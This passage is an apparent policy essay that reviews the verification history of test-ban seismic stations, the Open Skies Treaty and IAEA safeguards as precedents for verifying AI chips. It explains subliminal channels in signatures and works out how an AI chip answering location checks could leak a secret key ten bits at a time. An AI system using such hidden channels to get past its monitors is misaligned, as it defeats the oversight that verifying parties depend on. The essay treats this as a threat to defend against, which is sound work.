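The United States began detecting Soviet tests to gather intelligence, years before there was a treaty to verify. In September 1949 an American weather plane collected radioactive dust from the first Soviet test, and the Air Force then built a secret network of sensors. When testing moved underground and released much less dust, seismometers became the main tool. In 1959 the government started Vela Uniform, a research programme on detecting underground explosions, and in the 1960s it paid for a worldwide network of about 120 standard seismograph stations. Scientists could use recordings from those stations, but the Air Force kept the recordings from its own network secret.

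A seismometer records several kinds of wave from a distant shock. In the rock just below the Earth's crust, the fastest travel at about 8 kilometres per second and a slower kind at about 4.5, so each second between their arrivals adds roughly 10 kilometres to the distance. Distances from several stations together give the location. An explosion pushes rock outward in all directions, while in an earthquake the two sides of a fault slide past each other. An explosion therefore usually produces weaker surface waves than an earthquake with the same initial jolt. This difference is hard to see in a faint signal, and a country could muffle a test by holding it in a large underground cavity. The United States therefore wanted stations inside the Soviet Union.

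According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, the Soviet Union regarded attempts to verify military activities before disarmament as "tantamount to espionage", and it still largely held this view during the test-ban talks of the late 1950s. In 1958 experts from both blocs agreed in Geneva on a design for a monitoring network with 160 to 170 land stations, but their governments then argued over how many foreigners would staff the Soviet ones.

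In December 1962, however, Nikita Khrushchev offered to accept three automatic seismic stations. Foreigners could help deliver the sealed equipment, with precautions against spying. The two governments still could not agree on inspections, because the United States came down only to seven a year and the Soviet Union would not go above three. So in 1963 they banned tests everywhere except underground. Soviet officials seem to have feared travelling inspectors more than fixed machines, which made unattended stations the more promising option.

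### Data that both countries could trust

*Nuclear Command and Control*, a textbook chapter, describes how engineers planned to protect the stations. The seismometers would sit in a steel tube inside a borehole filled with concrete, and they would record the shaking if anyone tried to dig them out. But the data would still have to cross the host's territory, where the host could replace the recording of an explosion with one from a quiet day.

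The cryptographer Gustavus Simmons worked on this part of the problem at Sandia National Laboratories. Encrypting everything the station sent with a key shared only by the station and the monitor would prevent the host from forging data. But it would also prevent the host from reading the data, so the host could not tell whether the station was sending measurements of ground movement or military secrets.

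*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) describes a partial remedy in which the monitor gives the host each key after the station has sent the message encrypted with it. The host can then check the message but can no longer block it. If the monitor handed over the key earlier, the host could use it to encrypt false data.

In the better solution, the station signs readable data with a private key, and both countries hold the matching public key. The host can examine each message before letting it leave but cannot forge one.

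| Method | Can the host forge data? | Can the host check the message before it leaves? |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected data | Yes | Yes |
| Encryption with a key kept from the host | No | No |
| Encryption with a key released afterwards | No | No, only later |
| Readable data with a digital signature | No | Yes |

In Simmons's example, the station adds 16 zeros to a 48-bit reading and transforms all 64 bits with its private key. Anyone with the public key can reverse the transformation and look for the zeros. Only 2⁴⁸ of the 2⁶⁴ possible messages pass this test, so a forger who guesses has one chance in 65,536.

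The two countries also had to decide who would create the private key. If an official knew it, a government could disown an embarrassing message by claiming that the official had defected and forged it. In the design that *Nuclear Command and Control* describes, both countries seal the station, which then generates its own key.

To guard against hidden functions, one country would build several stations and the other would choose some to dismantle. This works much better for seismic stations than for AI chips, because a treaty needs few stations. If the builder altered one of ten stations and the other country dismantled nine, the altered station would have a 10% chance of being installed.

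In 1988 Simmons proposed linking two or more authentication systems, so that each country had to trust only the part it had supplied. According to *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, nobody could forge a message unless all the parties conspired, and no party had to keep any data secret from another. Simmons called this a complete technical solution, though it assumed the instruments were working properly.

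### Hiding information in a valid signature

Simmons had also discovered that a station could hide information in a signature even if the host read every message. The hidden route is called a subliminal channel.

In the simplest version, the station has two private keys that both match the same public key. It signs with the first to send a hidden 0 and with the second to send a hidden 1. The host checks the signature and sees the expected reading. The monitor knows both private keys, so it can work out which one the station used.

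Spying in this way weakens the monitor's own protection. Twice as many messages now pass the test, so a forger's chance doubles to one in 32,768. Hiding ten bits would raise it to one in 64. But some later signature schemes had enough spare capacity to hide messages without this loss of protection. Simmons showed how two of them could carry a hidden message as long as the open one. Another cryptographer broke one of the two within about a week, but the other was not broken.

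*The Newton Channel*, by Anderson, Vaudenay and colleagues, describes a cruder method that does not need an unusual key. In the ElGamal signature scheme, the signer picks a fresh random number for each signature, and different numbers give different valid signatures for the same message. A dishonest station could keep trying numbers until the last ten bits of one part of the signature matched the secret it wanted to send. Each attempt has a 1 in 1,024 chance of success, so the station would need about a thousand on average.

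Separately from the seismic stations, the United States considered a scheme in 1978 to let the Soviet Union count Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which ones were occupied, according to Simmons (1998) in *The history of subliminal channels*. Ten bits can distinguish 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possibilities, enough to give each silo its own number.

ScienceBlogs' *Revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018) summarises a longer account by Simmons of a plan in which the Americans would have moved 100 missiles among 1,000 silos. A sealed unit in each silo, containing a cryptographic module built by the Soviet Union, would have reported whether a missile was there. As the host this time, the United States had the same worry about a rival's device that Soviet officials had about American ones. If the module hid the silo's number in its signature, Soviet planners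 would know which 100 silos to attack.

The ten-bit calculation is correct, but Simmons recalls that the first subliminal channels carried only a couple of bits, although by 1998 some could carry a couple of hundred. Two bits would narrow 1,000 silos to about 250. A module could have sent the full number over five messages, but the Soviet Union would have needed to know that all five came from the same silo, and the missile might have moved by then. According to ScienceBlogs, the NSA thought the trick would work in theory but would be easy to prevent. A reader there doubted that Simmons had remembered the missile limits correctly. The United States never used the scheme, and Simmons attributed this to its cost.

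*Subliminal-Free Authentication and Signature* (Desmedt, 1988) describes how the host can block such channels. The station first commits to a secret number, so that it cannot change the number later. The host then supplies a random number, and the station has to use the product of the two in its signature, so it can no longer choose a number that encodes a message. Before the station starts work, the host also asks for mathematical proof that the public key has the right form.

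A device could still send information by slightly varying the timing of its messages, as Desmedt notes. It could also hide information in the data themselves. *On the Limits of Steganography* (Anderson and Petitcolas, 1998) describes programs that hide messages in the least significant bits of pictures, where small changes are invisible. The last digits of a seismic reading are mostly noise, so the host might not notice if a station altered them. The two countries could agree to round off those digits, though this would make the station somewhat less sensitive.

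An AI chip that signs its replies to a location check could leak information in the same way. At ten bits per reply, it could leak a 256-bit encryption key in 26 replies. Stealing a model directly would be impractical, since a terabyte of weights would take 800 billion replies, or about 25,000 years at one per second. Protecting secret keys would therefore be most urgent. Desmedt's method could do this, but extra exchanges during a timed check would make the chip seem farther away. A delay of a tenth of a millisecond adds 15 kilometres to the maximum distance. To avoid this delay, the host and the chip would have to settle their random numbers before the check began.

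A host needs to know the signature method to run such a defence, which is a strong reason to publish it. Publication also lets outsiders test accusations. When the US government proposed the Digital Signature Algorithm as a standard in the early 1990s, some critics said it seemed designed to hold as much hidden information as possible, which a senior NSA official denied. Anderson and colleagues later found that the official was right, because the design closes a high-capacity channel that ordinary ElGamal signatures leave open, although the slower trial-and-error channel remained.

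Simmons also used openness to get help. The treaty work was classified, so in 1983 Simmons presented the problem to academics as a story about two prisoners who pass messages through a warden. Anderson and Petitcolas call the story a ruse to draw attention to treaty verification. The solution from Desmedt, a university researcher, came five years later.

### From an expert group to stations in Kazakhstan

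Scientists from both blocs had meanwhile been working together on the wider network. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts to design an international exchange of seismic data. The group held its first worldwide trial only in 1984, when participants shared basic measurements such as the arrival times of waves. In a second trial in 1991, they exchanged full recordings.

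In talks with the United States and Britain between 1977 and 1980, the Soviet Union agreed in principle to ten high-quality seismic stations on its territory, but the talks ended without a treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union had also signed two treaties in the 1970s that limited the size of underground nuclear explosions and provided for exchanges of geological and seismic data. SIPRI noted that those provisions remained untested in the mid-1980s because neither treaty had been ratified.

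Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985, stopped Soviet tests that August and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused. It questioned whether a ban could be verified, but it also wanted to keep testing weapons. Gorbachev could undermine the objection about verification by letting American scientists record data near the Soviet test site.

In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up stations near each country's main test site. By July, American seismologists were recording at Karkaralinsk in Kazakhstan, about 200 kilometres from the Soviet site at Semipalatinsk. Soviet scientists worked alongside them, and because people from both countries could watch the instruments, the project did not depend on sealed boreholes or elaborate signatures.

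When the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, its military made the Americans switch off their equipment during the explosions. The stations had shown that foreign scientists could work in a secretive region and measure how well its rock carried seismic waves, but they had not monitored a Soviet test. In 1988, each government measured an explosion at the other's test site.

### The test-ban monitoring system

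The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions. Negotiations in Geneva ended on 9 August 1996 without the unanimity the conference required, and the UN General Assembly adopted the text by vote on 10 September (IPPNW, *30 years later*, 2026). The treaty opened for signature two weeks later.

The treaty provides for 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. Of the stations, 170 are seismic, about as many as the experts of 1958 wanted on land. Others detect sound in the oceans or very low-pitched sound in the air, and the rest sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. At the end of 2025, 293 stations were certified, including 155 seismic stations, according to the *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of the CTBTO, the Vienna organisation preparing for the treaty to take effect. Another station, in Antarctica, received its certificate on 5 October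 2026.

Host countries own and operate their stations, usually through a university, research institute or government agency. A group at the University of Alaska Fairbanks owns the Antarctic station, runs 21 others and monitors nuclear activity for the US government, according to the university's *UAF installs final U.S. piece in nuclear treaty monitoring system*. The group designed and installed the station and began sending data in March. The CTBTO certified it about seven months later.

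The CTBTO's certification of monitoring stations is a strong form of neutral certification. The organization answers to all the states that have signed the treaty, and its staff of almost 300 come from more than 90 countries. To be certified, a station must meet technical specifications and performance standards, and the CTBTO reviews it again after any major equipment change. In 2025 the CTBTO certified an infrasound station in China, and two Chinese radionuclide stations received maintenance visits. The United States and China both accept the CTBTO as the certifier of equipment on their own territory.

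The stations send their data to Vienna, where analysts look for possible explosions. Every signatory can obtain the raw data and the analysis. Within hours of a suspected test, all of them receive its estimated location, time, depth and size, according to CTBTO (2026). The system detected all six of North Korea's declared tests. A government that doubts the analysis can repeat it, and the CTBTO has helped many countries set up data centres to do so.

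This openness has limits. Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution* classes the seismic data as information shared among members rather than published. Researchers can obtain selected data, and tsunami warning centres can receive some almost immediately, but India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed the treaty and have no right to the full service. Members with equal access are also not equally well informed, because the United States still has its own secret network. The treaty lets a state cite evidence from such sources when requesting an inspection.

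A host country that operates its own station can also stop it from transmitting. In August 2019, several Russian radionuclide stations stopped transmitting in the days after a fatal explosion during a missile test in northern Russia. Operators reported network problems, and Moscow said that sending the data was voluntary. Digital signatures can expose false data, but they cannot make a host send data. Stations in neighbouring countries can make up for some of the missing data, because seismic waves and radioactive gases cross borders. Computation in a data centre produces no such cross-border signal, so an AI agreement would need a firm rule on what happens when a chip stops reporting.

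### Why Moscow accepted the stations

Publishing the method was not enough to make inspection acceptable to the Soviet government. Soviet seismologists understood the science in 1958, when they helped design the Geneva network, but their government kept resisting foreign staff and inspectors for decades. The shared science still made the later agreement much easier to reach, because the experts who met from 1976 could compare instruments, run trials and settle technical disputes before their governments were ready for a treaty.

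Simmons's work solved a real problem, but it does not explain the timing either. The linked authentication scheme appeared in 1988, two years after American seismologists began recording in Kazakhstan under much simpler arrangements. Authentication matters more in the permanent system, where stations run for years without a foreigner present.

Gorbachev's decision is the best explanation for the breakthrough. The stations opened 16 months after he took office, before any treaty required them or any neutral body had certified them. The Soviet Union also accepted on-site inspections of military exercises in Europe in September 1986 and of missile sites in December 1987, so its attitude to verification in general had changed. Still, the offers of 1962 and the late 1970s show that earlier leaders could accept instruments on Soviet soil when they wanted an agreement.

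Shared operation and equal access help explain why the arrangement outlasted Gorbachev. Host ownership addressed the old Soviet objection to foreign staff. Equal access gave Moscow data from American stations on the same terms as Washington got data from Russian ones. A network that sent data only to the United States would probably have lost Russian cooperation when relations deteriorated, though nobody can test that.

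States have accepted the monitoring system more fully than the treaty. By July 2026, 188 states had signed the treaty and 179 had ratified it, but it cannot enter into force until nine more of the 44 states named in it ratify, including the United States, China and Russia. Until then, no member can demand an on-site inspection. Russia ratified in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023, saying it wanted to be on equal terms with the United States, which had never ratified, but that it would keep its monitoring stations running.

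## Aircraft and sensor certification under the Open Skies Treaty

An aircraft with a camera can photograph every airfield and missile site on its route, whereas a seismic station records only ground movement. The Soviet Union refused to allow such flights in 1955, but Russia later accepted them for almost twenty years under the Open Skies Treaty, whose members certified one another's aircraft and cameras.

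### Eisenhower's proposal in 1955

President Eisenhower proposed mutual overflights at a summit in Geneva on 21 July 1955. The United States and the Soviet Union would exchange plans of their military establishments and let each other photograph them from the air. Boulden's *Open Skies* (1990) traces the idea to a panel of American advisers who wanted to test whether Moscow was serious about disarmament. If it was not, the United States could spend more to keep its military lead.

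In *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva*, the American diplomat Bohlen (1955) described Nikita Khrushchev's reaction that evening as "100 percent negative". Khrushchev said the flights would only confirm the fragmentary information that both intelligence services already had and leave armaments unchanged. Eisenhower later recalled that Khrushchev called the idea a "bald espionage plot".

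The offer was reciprocal, and Khrushchev understood how aerial cameras worked. But the United States would have benefited more, because the Soviet Union kept far more of its military activity secret. The Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* reports that Moscow believed this too. The suspicion of spying was also reasonable. The United States was already developing the U-2 spy plane, which flew over the Soviet Union without permission from 1956 until Soviet forces shot one down in May 1960. Boulden finds no evidence that Eisenhower made the offer to legalise those flights, but Soviet leaders had no way to know that.

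### What had changed by 1992

By the late 1980s both superpowers were photographing each other from satellites, so aircraft had less left to reveal. The Congressional Research Service notes that when the United States signed the treaty, most analysts thought it would add little to what satellites already showed. Smaller countries, most of which had no satellites of their own, stood to gain more.

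President George H. W. Bush revived the idea in May 1989, partly to test Mikhail Gorbachev's policy of openness. The Soviet newspaper *Pravda* dismissed Bush's ideas as "offers from the past", but the Soviet foreign minister agreed to Open Skies in principle that September.

When talks began in 1990, NATO wanted each country to fly its own aircraft and share the results within its alliance. The Warsaw Pact wanted a common fleet and a common data centre open to all members, and the Soviet Union insisted on supplying any aircraft that flew over its territory. Those talks stalled. By the time governments signed the treaty in Helsinki on 24 March 1992, the Warsaw Pact and the Soviet Union no longer existed. But the treaty largely met two of their demands, so Moscow was joining a system it had helped to shape. An observed country could choose to provide the aircraft itself, and every member could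 obtain the images.

Russia did not ratify the treaty until 2001. Spitzer (2019), in *Cooperative transparency*, blames a deadlock between President Boris Yeltsin and parliament, and the Russian military's fear of espionage. Russian officials came to see the treaty as a cheap way to obtain information. Meanwhile, members made more than 400 trial flights, so they had tested the procedures thoroughly before the treaty took effect on 1 January 2002. The treaty eventually had 34 members.

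### How members certified an aircraft

The *Treaty on Open Skies* (1992) allows only certain kinds of sensor and limits the detail that each can record.

| Sensor | Finest detail allowed on the ground |
|---|---|
| Film and video cameras | 30 centimetres |
| Infrared scanners, which detect heat | 50 centimetres |
| Imaging radar | 3 metres |

At the treaty's resolution limit of 30 centimetres, an analyst can recognise a tank but not the antenna on it. Sensors must also be commercially available to all members, so a country cannot observe its rivals with a camera they are unable to buy. This is close to the opposite of an export control, which restricts who can buy a technology.

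The same camera records finer detail from lower down, so in practice the limit for a camera is a minimum height. For a digital camera:

ground covered by one pixel = height × pixel width ÷ focal length of the lens

Germany bought cameras with pixels 0.0046 millimetres wide for its new Open Skies aircraft. With a 90-millimetre lens at 5,870 metres, each pixel covers 5,870 × 0.0046 ÷ 90 = 0.3 metres. At half that height, each pixel would cover 0.15 metres, which would break the treaty's resolution limit. Certifying the camera is therefore of little use unless someone also checks the aircraft's altitude.

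Members carried out the certification themselves, without a neutral laboratory. The treaty's annexes, reproduced in Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Open Skies Treaty*, set out the procedure:

1. The country presenting the aircraft invites all members at least 60 days ahead. Two weeks before the examination, it sends the participants a description of every part of each sensor.
2. Visiting experts examine the aircraft on the ground for up to three eight-hour periods. They have access to the whole aircraft, and the owner must open any panels that hide a sensor. They may take measurements and keep their notes private, but they may not damage or alter anything.
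3. The owner flies the aircraft over a target made of black and white bars of different widths. The narrowest bar that the examiners can distinguish in the image gives the camera's resolution at that height.
4. The participants analyse the results together and write a report. If they cannot agree on it, the aircraft may not fly missions. Members that stayed away cannot reject the report.

Only one aircraft of each type has to be certified, so the observed country can inspect each aircraft that arrives for a mission. It can send up to ten inspectors for eight hours before the mission, with X-ray and ultrasound equipment and a video probe, to check that the aircraft matches the certified one and carries no other equipment. The inspectors can also ask for a test flight of up to two hours. If the owner cannot satisfy them, their government can prohibit the mission. Unlike a thorough examination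 of an AI chip, this check leaves the aircraft fit to fly, so inspectors can repeat it every time one arrives.

Further precautions cover the mission itself. The observed country learns the route about 24 hours ahead, so it has time to cover sensitive equipment. Its monitors sit beside the sensor operators and check the aircraft's altitude. The crew may not transmit sensor data during the flight, and the cameras have covers that can be removed only from outside the aircraft, so nobody can take pictures on the way in or out. After landing, both sides seal the recordings and supervise the processing. With digital cameras, they also watch the raw data being deleted, and the software must be documented for all members. Both countries receive a copy of the images, and other members can request one, much as signatories of the test-ban treaty can obtain its monitoring data.

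### Russia's digital cameras

In 2013 Russia became the first member to present a digital camera for certification. A small Moscow company had built the system, OSDCAM 4060, from forty small cameras with commercially available chips and lenses. The United States took eight months longer than expected to sign. According to Spitzer, some American agencies suspected that the system could gather more information than film. Press accounts add that Washington feared Russia had understated the camera's performance or might manipulate the digital images. Despite these fears of hidden functions, officials who argued that a resolution of 30 centimetres meant the same on a digital camera as on film won the debate in Washington, and Russia began digital flights in July 2014.

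Senior American officers went on objecting to the camera. The Stimson Center reported that Admiral Cecil Haney, the head of US Strategic Command, said the treaty had become "a critical component of Russia's intelligence collection capability". Brookings' *The case for Open Skies* describes the alarm as surprising, since American officials helped to certify such sensors and the United States was developing its own. But Haney's complaint applied even if the certification was sound, because a camera could do exactly what its certificate allowed and still help Russian intelligence. Khrushchev had made much the same objection in 1955 about helping American intelligence.

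The next dispute concerned the Tupolev Tu-214ON, a new aircraft carrying a camera that members had already approved on two older Russian types. From 2 to 11 September 2018, 72 experts from 23 countries examined it at Kubinka, near Moscow, according to TASS. Sergei Ryzhkov, the Russian official in charge, said 22 delegations had concluded from the test images that the camera met the resolution limit at all four of its operating heights (UAWire's *US disallows Russia to use new Tu-214 for Open Skies observation flights*). Only the United States refused to sign, and Ryzhkov said the head of its delegation had cited instructions from Washington and given no reason.

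Reif's *U.S. Reverses Course on Open Skies Treaty* (2018) describes how Washington changed its position within days. On 18 September, Andrea Thompson, the under secretary of state for arms control, told senators that the government "had to consult with some additional technical experts". The next day, the United States told the other treaty members that it would certify the aircraft. A State Department official then said that a review had verified that the aircraft and sensor met all the treaty's requirements. A Pentagon spokesman confirmed to Russian Aviation that the United States signed on 24 September (*US certifies Russian Tu-214 aircraft for Open Skies Treaty flights*, 2018).

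Nobody has shown what the extra consultation was about. Thompson's explanation is possible, because the aircraft was new even though the camera was not. But American experts had just spent ten days at Kubinka, and their government never announced finding a defect. The War Zone's *Russia Looks To Repurpose Surveillance Jets After Open Skies Treaty Exit* suggests that the refusal may well have been political, which seems more likely. The American technical finding eventually agreed with everyone else's.

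The signature had no immediate effect because no member flew an observation mission in 2018. Spitzer (2018), in *The Open Skies Treaty as a transparency regime*, explains that Georgia would not accept a Russian flight over its territory and blocked the whole year's schedule. The dispute dated from Russia's recognition of two breakaway Georgian regions, Abkhazia and South Ossetia, as independent states in 2008. Members agreed on a 2019 schedule only after Russia stopped asking for a flight over Georgia.

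### The two withdrawals

Washington's formal complaints were about where Russia let other countries fly. The treaty keeps flights at least 10 kilometres from the border of any non-member. Russia applied this rule to its borders with Abkhazia and South Ossetia, although the other members considered both regions part of Georgia, a treaty member. In 2014 Russia also limited flights over Kaliningrad, its heavily armed territory between Poland and Lithuania, to 500 kilometres. It said that one flight could still photograph up to 98% of the area. Spitzer thinks that full coverage would require an almost cloudless sky, but that a flight in good conditions could capture most of the known military sites.

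In response, the United States shortened Russian flights over Hawaii and closed some airfields to overnight stops. Russia closed three of its airfields to American missions.

The Trump administration announced in May 2020 that it would leave the treaty, and the withdrawal took effect on 22 November. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo said America was more secure because Russia "remains in noncompliance with its obligations" (Reif and Bugos, 2020, *U.S. Completes Open Skies Treaty Withdrawal*). Many American allies had wanted the United States to stay. Some in Europe feared losing a valuable means of monitoring Russia (Masters, *Open Skies*).

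After the United States left the treaty, Russia could no longer photograph American territory, although the NATO members still in the treaty could photograph Russia. Moscow asked those members to guarantee that they would not pass the images to Washington, and later complained that they had not supported its proposals. On 15 January 2021 Russia announced that it would begin to withdraw, but indicated that it could reverse the decision if the United States signalled that it would rejoin (European Leadership Network's *Open Skies in the Arctic* (2021)). The Biden administration told allies that rejoining could "send the wrong message to Russia" if Russia's violations continued. Russia's withdrawal took effect on 18 December 2021.

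### What certification could and could not settle

One reading of this history, favourable to certification, is that joint examination dealt with the fear of hidden functions, and the treaty then failed over compliance and the wider relationship between Russia and the West. Deep Cuts, a group of arms control researchers, wrote that the treaty had benefited its members for almost twenty years. Members flew about 100 missions in a typical year. Western countries made some twenty flights along the Russian side of the Ukrainian border between April and July 2014, just after Russia annexed Crimea.

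The evidence mostly supports that argument. The suspicions of 2013 were about what the camera could really do, and they ended with a signed certification. Neither government gave a hidden function in the other's aircraft as its main reason for leaving. Because certification could only establish what a camera recorded from a given height, it could not settle whether Abkhazia was a state or whether Russia should have such good pictures of American bases.

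However, the treaty was a fairly easy test, because satellites had already revealed much of what the aircraft could see. A satellite can photograph a data centre's roof but cannot show what its chips are computing. A government that accepted a chip mechanism might therefore reveal much more than Russia or the United States did by accepting a flight.

Because the treaty's members controlled certification, the United States could trust the result, since its own experts had taken part, but it could also hold up an aircraft that every other participant had approved. A neutral laboratory could probably have certified that aircraft, the Tu-214ON, on time, but it could not have stopped the United States from closing airfields or leaving the treaty. American officers who disliked the camera would also have had less reason to accept the laboratory's findings.

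The certificates also lost their value when the treaty no longer applied. Janes' *Russia to retrofit and rerole Open Skies aircraft* reported that the Russian state company Rostec listed new capabilities for the two Tu-214ONs in April 2021. According to The War Zone, the Russian military would probably reinstall a sharper camera from an earlier design. Other countries could at least keep those aircraft out of their airspace. But if an AI agreement collapsed, the chip mechanisms would still be inside each side's data centres, and whoever held the signing keys could still change what the mechanisms did.

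## Nuclear safeguards, from supplier's condition to international inspection

Nuclear inspection began on less equal terms than the Open Skies Treaty, under which every member could observe every other. The United States kept its nuclear technology secret after 1945, but from the mid-1950s it sold reactors and fuel to countries that let it check how they used them. In the 1960s it began to hand those checks to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-affiliated body. Almost every country without nuclear weapons now accepts IAEA safeguards, the accounting and inspections used to check whether anyone is diverting nuclear material to weapons.

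Nuclear safeguards began as a supplier's condition and developed into international inspection, which makes them the closest precedent for turning an export-control chip mechanism into a way to verify an agreement. But the United States and the Soviet Union used safeguards mostly to check on other countries, not on each other.

### American secrecy and conditional sales

In November 1945 the American, British and Canadian leaders said they would share basic nuclear science only once there were "effective reciprocal and enforceable safeguards" against military use. The following summer the US Congress passed the McMahon Act, which applied the same condition to information about industrial uses. The three governments also tried to corner the market in uranium, and for several years they bought almost all that was mined outside the Soviet bloc.

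Fischer's *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* gives the fullest account of what came next. Fischer helped negotiate the IAEA's statute and then worked there for more than twenty years, and the agency published the book, so it presents an insider's view, though a fairly candid one.

At first, both superpowers proposed more equal arrangements. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to UN talks, suggested an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, with no government able to veto its decisions. The Soviet Union wanted existing bombs destroyed before any controls began. A year later it proposed reports and inspections much like those most countries accept today, except that they would have covered both superpowers. The United States and its allies rejected the plan as too weak.

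Secrecy preserved the American monopoly only briefly. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 and Britain in 1952, and American companies began to fear losing civilian sales to British and Canadian competitors. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed an international agency that would collect nuclear material from the countries with weapons and supply it for peaceful use. Congress relaxed the law in 1954. By the end of 1959 Washington had signed nuclear cooperation agreements with 42 countries, most of which provided that the IAEA would eventually take over the inspections. The Soviet Union offered its customers easier terms. They had to promise peaceful use and return the used fuel, which contains plutonium, but they did not have to admit inspectors.

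### How inspectors account for nuclear material

A nuclear inspector works much like an auditor in a warehouse. The plant's operator records every delivery, shipment and change in the material, and reports the totals to the IAEA. Inspectors then compare the records with what they can count and measure themselves:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

Accounting for nuclear material is fairly simple at a reactor, where most of it is in fuel assemblies that inspectors can count. It is harder at a reprocessing plant, which dissolves used fuel to extract plutonium, because inspectors have to measure liquids and powders. In a 1967 trial at a plant in New York State, ten inspectors followed ten tons of used fuel through the process and ended with less than 0.3% unaccounted for. That was a good result, but at a plant that extracts 8 tonnes of plutonium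 a year, 0.3% is 24 kilograms, about three times what the IAEA treats as enough for a first bomb.

AI chips would be easier to count than plutonium because each is a separate object, but a finished computation leaves no material for an inspector to measure.

### India's objections

The first eight countries to draft the IAEA's statute were the United States, some of its allies and several uranium producers. India, Brazil, the Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia joined them in February 1956. India wanted to wait until the agency was running and then decide on safeguards case by case. It opposed checks on natural uranium because, it said, they would favour countries with their own mines. It also opposed extending safeguards to each new generation of material made from the original supply, because a country that once accepted help might then never be free of inspectors.

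Homi Bhabha, the physicist who led India's nuclear programme, objected most strongly to a clause that let the agency demand custody of surplus plutonium. He said this would give "23 gentlemen in Vienna", the agency's governors, power over every country that accepted its help. Several developing countries compared the whole system to colonialism.

These complaints were about power, so inspecting the inspectors' equipment could not have answered them. India knew exactly what the rules meant because it was helping to write them. It won several changes, including a softer plutonium clause and a limit on the agency's powers to matters relevant to each project. It also devised the formula for choosing governors, which in practice gave India a permanent seat. But this share in the design did not win India over. In June 1958 it proposed that the agency should not set up a safeguards division for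 the time being, and lost by 17 votes to 6.

India also had a practical interest in looser rules. It planned to run CIRUS, a Canadian-supplied research reactor, on natural uranium, and the reactor later produced the plutonium for India's first nuclear explosion.

### Why Moscow changed its position

The Soviet Union had doubted Eisenhower's plan from the start. Its foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, warned the Americans that spreading reactors would also spread material for bombs. His concern was valid, and the Americans could reply only that "ways could be found" to prevent it. Moscow joined the negotiations in 1955 anyway. According to *The Soviet Union and the Creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, Moscow hoped for political influence and scientific collaboration, and did not want the United States to dominate peaceful nuclear energy. It then supported India in opposing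 safeguards.

In 1958 the United States gave Moscow another reason to oppose safeguards by agreeing that EURATOM, the nuclear organisation of the European Community, would inspect American-supplied plants in its six member countries, rather than the IAEA. The IAEA's first director general, the former American congressman Sterling Cole, protested to Eisenhower, but Washington cared more about binding West Germany into Western Europe. The Soviet Union would therefore learn nothing from the IAEA about West Germany's nuclear industry, the one it distrusted most. By 1961 Soviet officials were describing safeguards as a capitalist web to hold back developing countries.

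The agency nevertheless began safeguards on a small scale. In January 1959 its board approved checks on a Japanese research reactor and the three tons of Canadian uranium that fuelled it. Inspectors made their first visit, to a reactor in Norway, in 1962.

In June 1963 the Soviet governor, Vassily Emelyanov, surprised the board by saying that Moscow had always considered safeguards the agency's most important task. Bertrand Goldschmidt, a French nuclear official, attributed the reversal to better relations with Washington after the Cuban missile crisis. Fischer adds that Moscow had quarrelled with China after helping it towards a bomb, but thinks the underlying cause was fear of West Germany.

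Better relations help explain the timing, but the German explanation best fits later Soviet behaviour. In 1966 Poland and Czechoslovakia offered to accept inspection of all their nuclear activities if West Germany did the same. During the talks on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Soviet Union refused to let EURATOM inspections replace the IAEA's, because it saw that as NATO allies inspecting themselves. Moscow had found the system useful, and its American origin no longer seemed to matter much.

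The Soviet Union still did not accept inspections at home. It first offered to open some civilian plants to the IAEA in 1982, and the agreement took effect in June 1985, 22 years after Emelyanov's announcement.

With Moscow's support, Washington began to insist that its customers accept IAEA inspectors in place of American ones. Every partner except Japan objected strongly at first, because they were on good terms with the Americans, while an IAEA inspector might come from a hostile country. They gave way because they needed American supplies. India also stopped objecting when the IAEA's board extended safeguards to large reactors in 1963. Fischer suggests this may be because Canada and the United States were then selling it power reactors.

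### The American and British offers of 1967

The proposed Non-Proliferation Treaty would require countries without nuclear weapons to put almost all their nuclear material under safeguards, while exempting the five recognised nuclear powers. West Germany, Japan and Italy worried that the treaty would hold back their nuclear industries.

President Lyndon Johnson answered on 2 December 1967 that the United States was not asking anyone to accept "safeguards that we are unwilling to accept ourselves". He offered to open all American nuclear activities to the IAEA except those with direct national security significance. Britain made a similar offer. Carter (1978), in *Message to the Senate Transmitting an Agreement on Nuclear Safeguards*, explained that Johnson had wanted to show that inspection would put no country at a commercial disadvantage. In January 1968, Johnson (1968), in *Statement by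 the President on the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, welcomed a joint American and Soviet treaty text that included an agreed article on safeguards.

The offers created much less equality than they promised. The American agreement took effect only in 1980, and the IAEA could never afford to inspect more than a few of the plants on offer. Hibbs (2013), in *LBJ's Safeguards Legacy*, explains that inspections cost money and that checking one more civilian plant in a country that already has nuclear weapons usually achieves little. Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated in 1996 that covering all nuclear material in the five recognised nuclear powers, India, Pakistan and Israel would take 35,000 person-days of inspection a year, compared with 8,200 for the IAEA's entire programme at the time.

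That reasoning would not apply to an AI agreement that limited both the United States and China. Safeguards at an American power station reveal little because the treaty allows the United States to have nuclear weapons. But if a treaty limited American AI training, American data centres would be among the most important places to inspect, and opening a token few would not satisfy China.

The industrial countries also wanted equal treatment among themselves. The EURATOM members without nuclear weapons would not ratify the treaty until they knew exactly what inspections they faced. Their negotiators first proposed that the IAEA only spot-check EURATOM's work, but they settled for inspections by both organisations, with EURATOM doing more of the work. Japan then demanded nearly identical terms. The IAEA justified these arrangements on technical grounds. Fischer calls this a "convenient fiction",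 since their real purpose was to secure ratification. The five European countries ratified in 1975 and Japan in 1976.

### The suppliers' group and India's exemption

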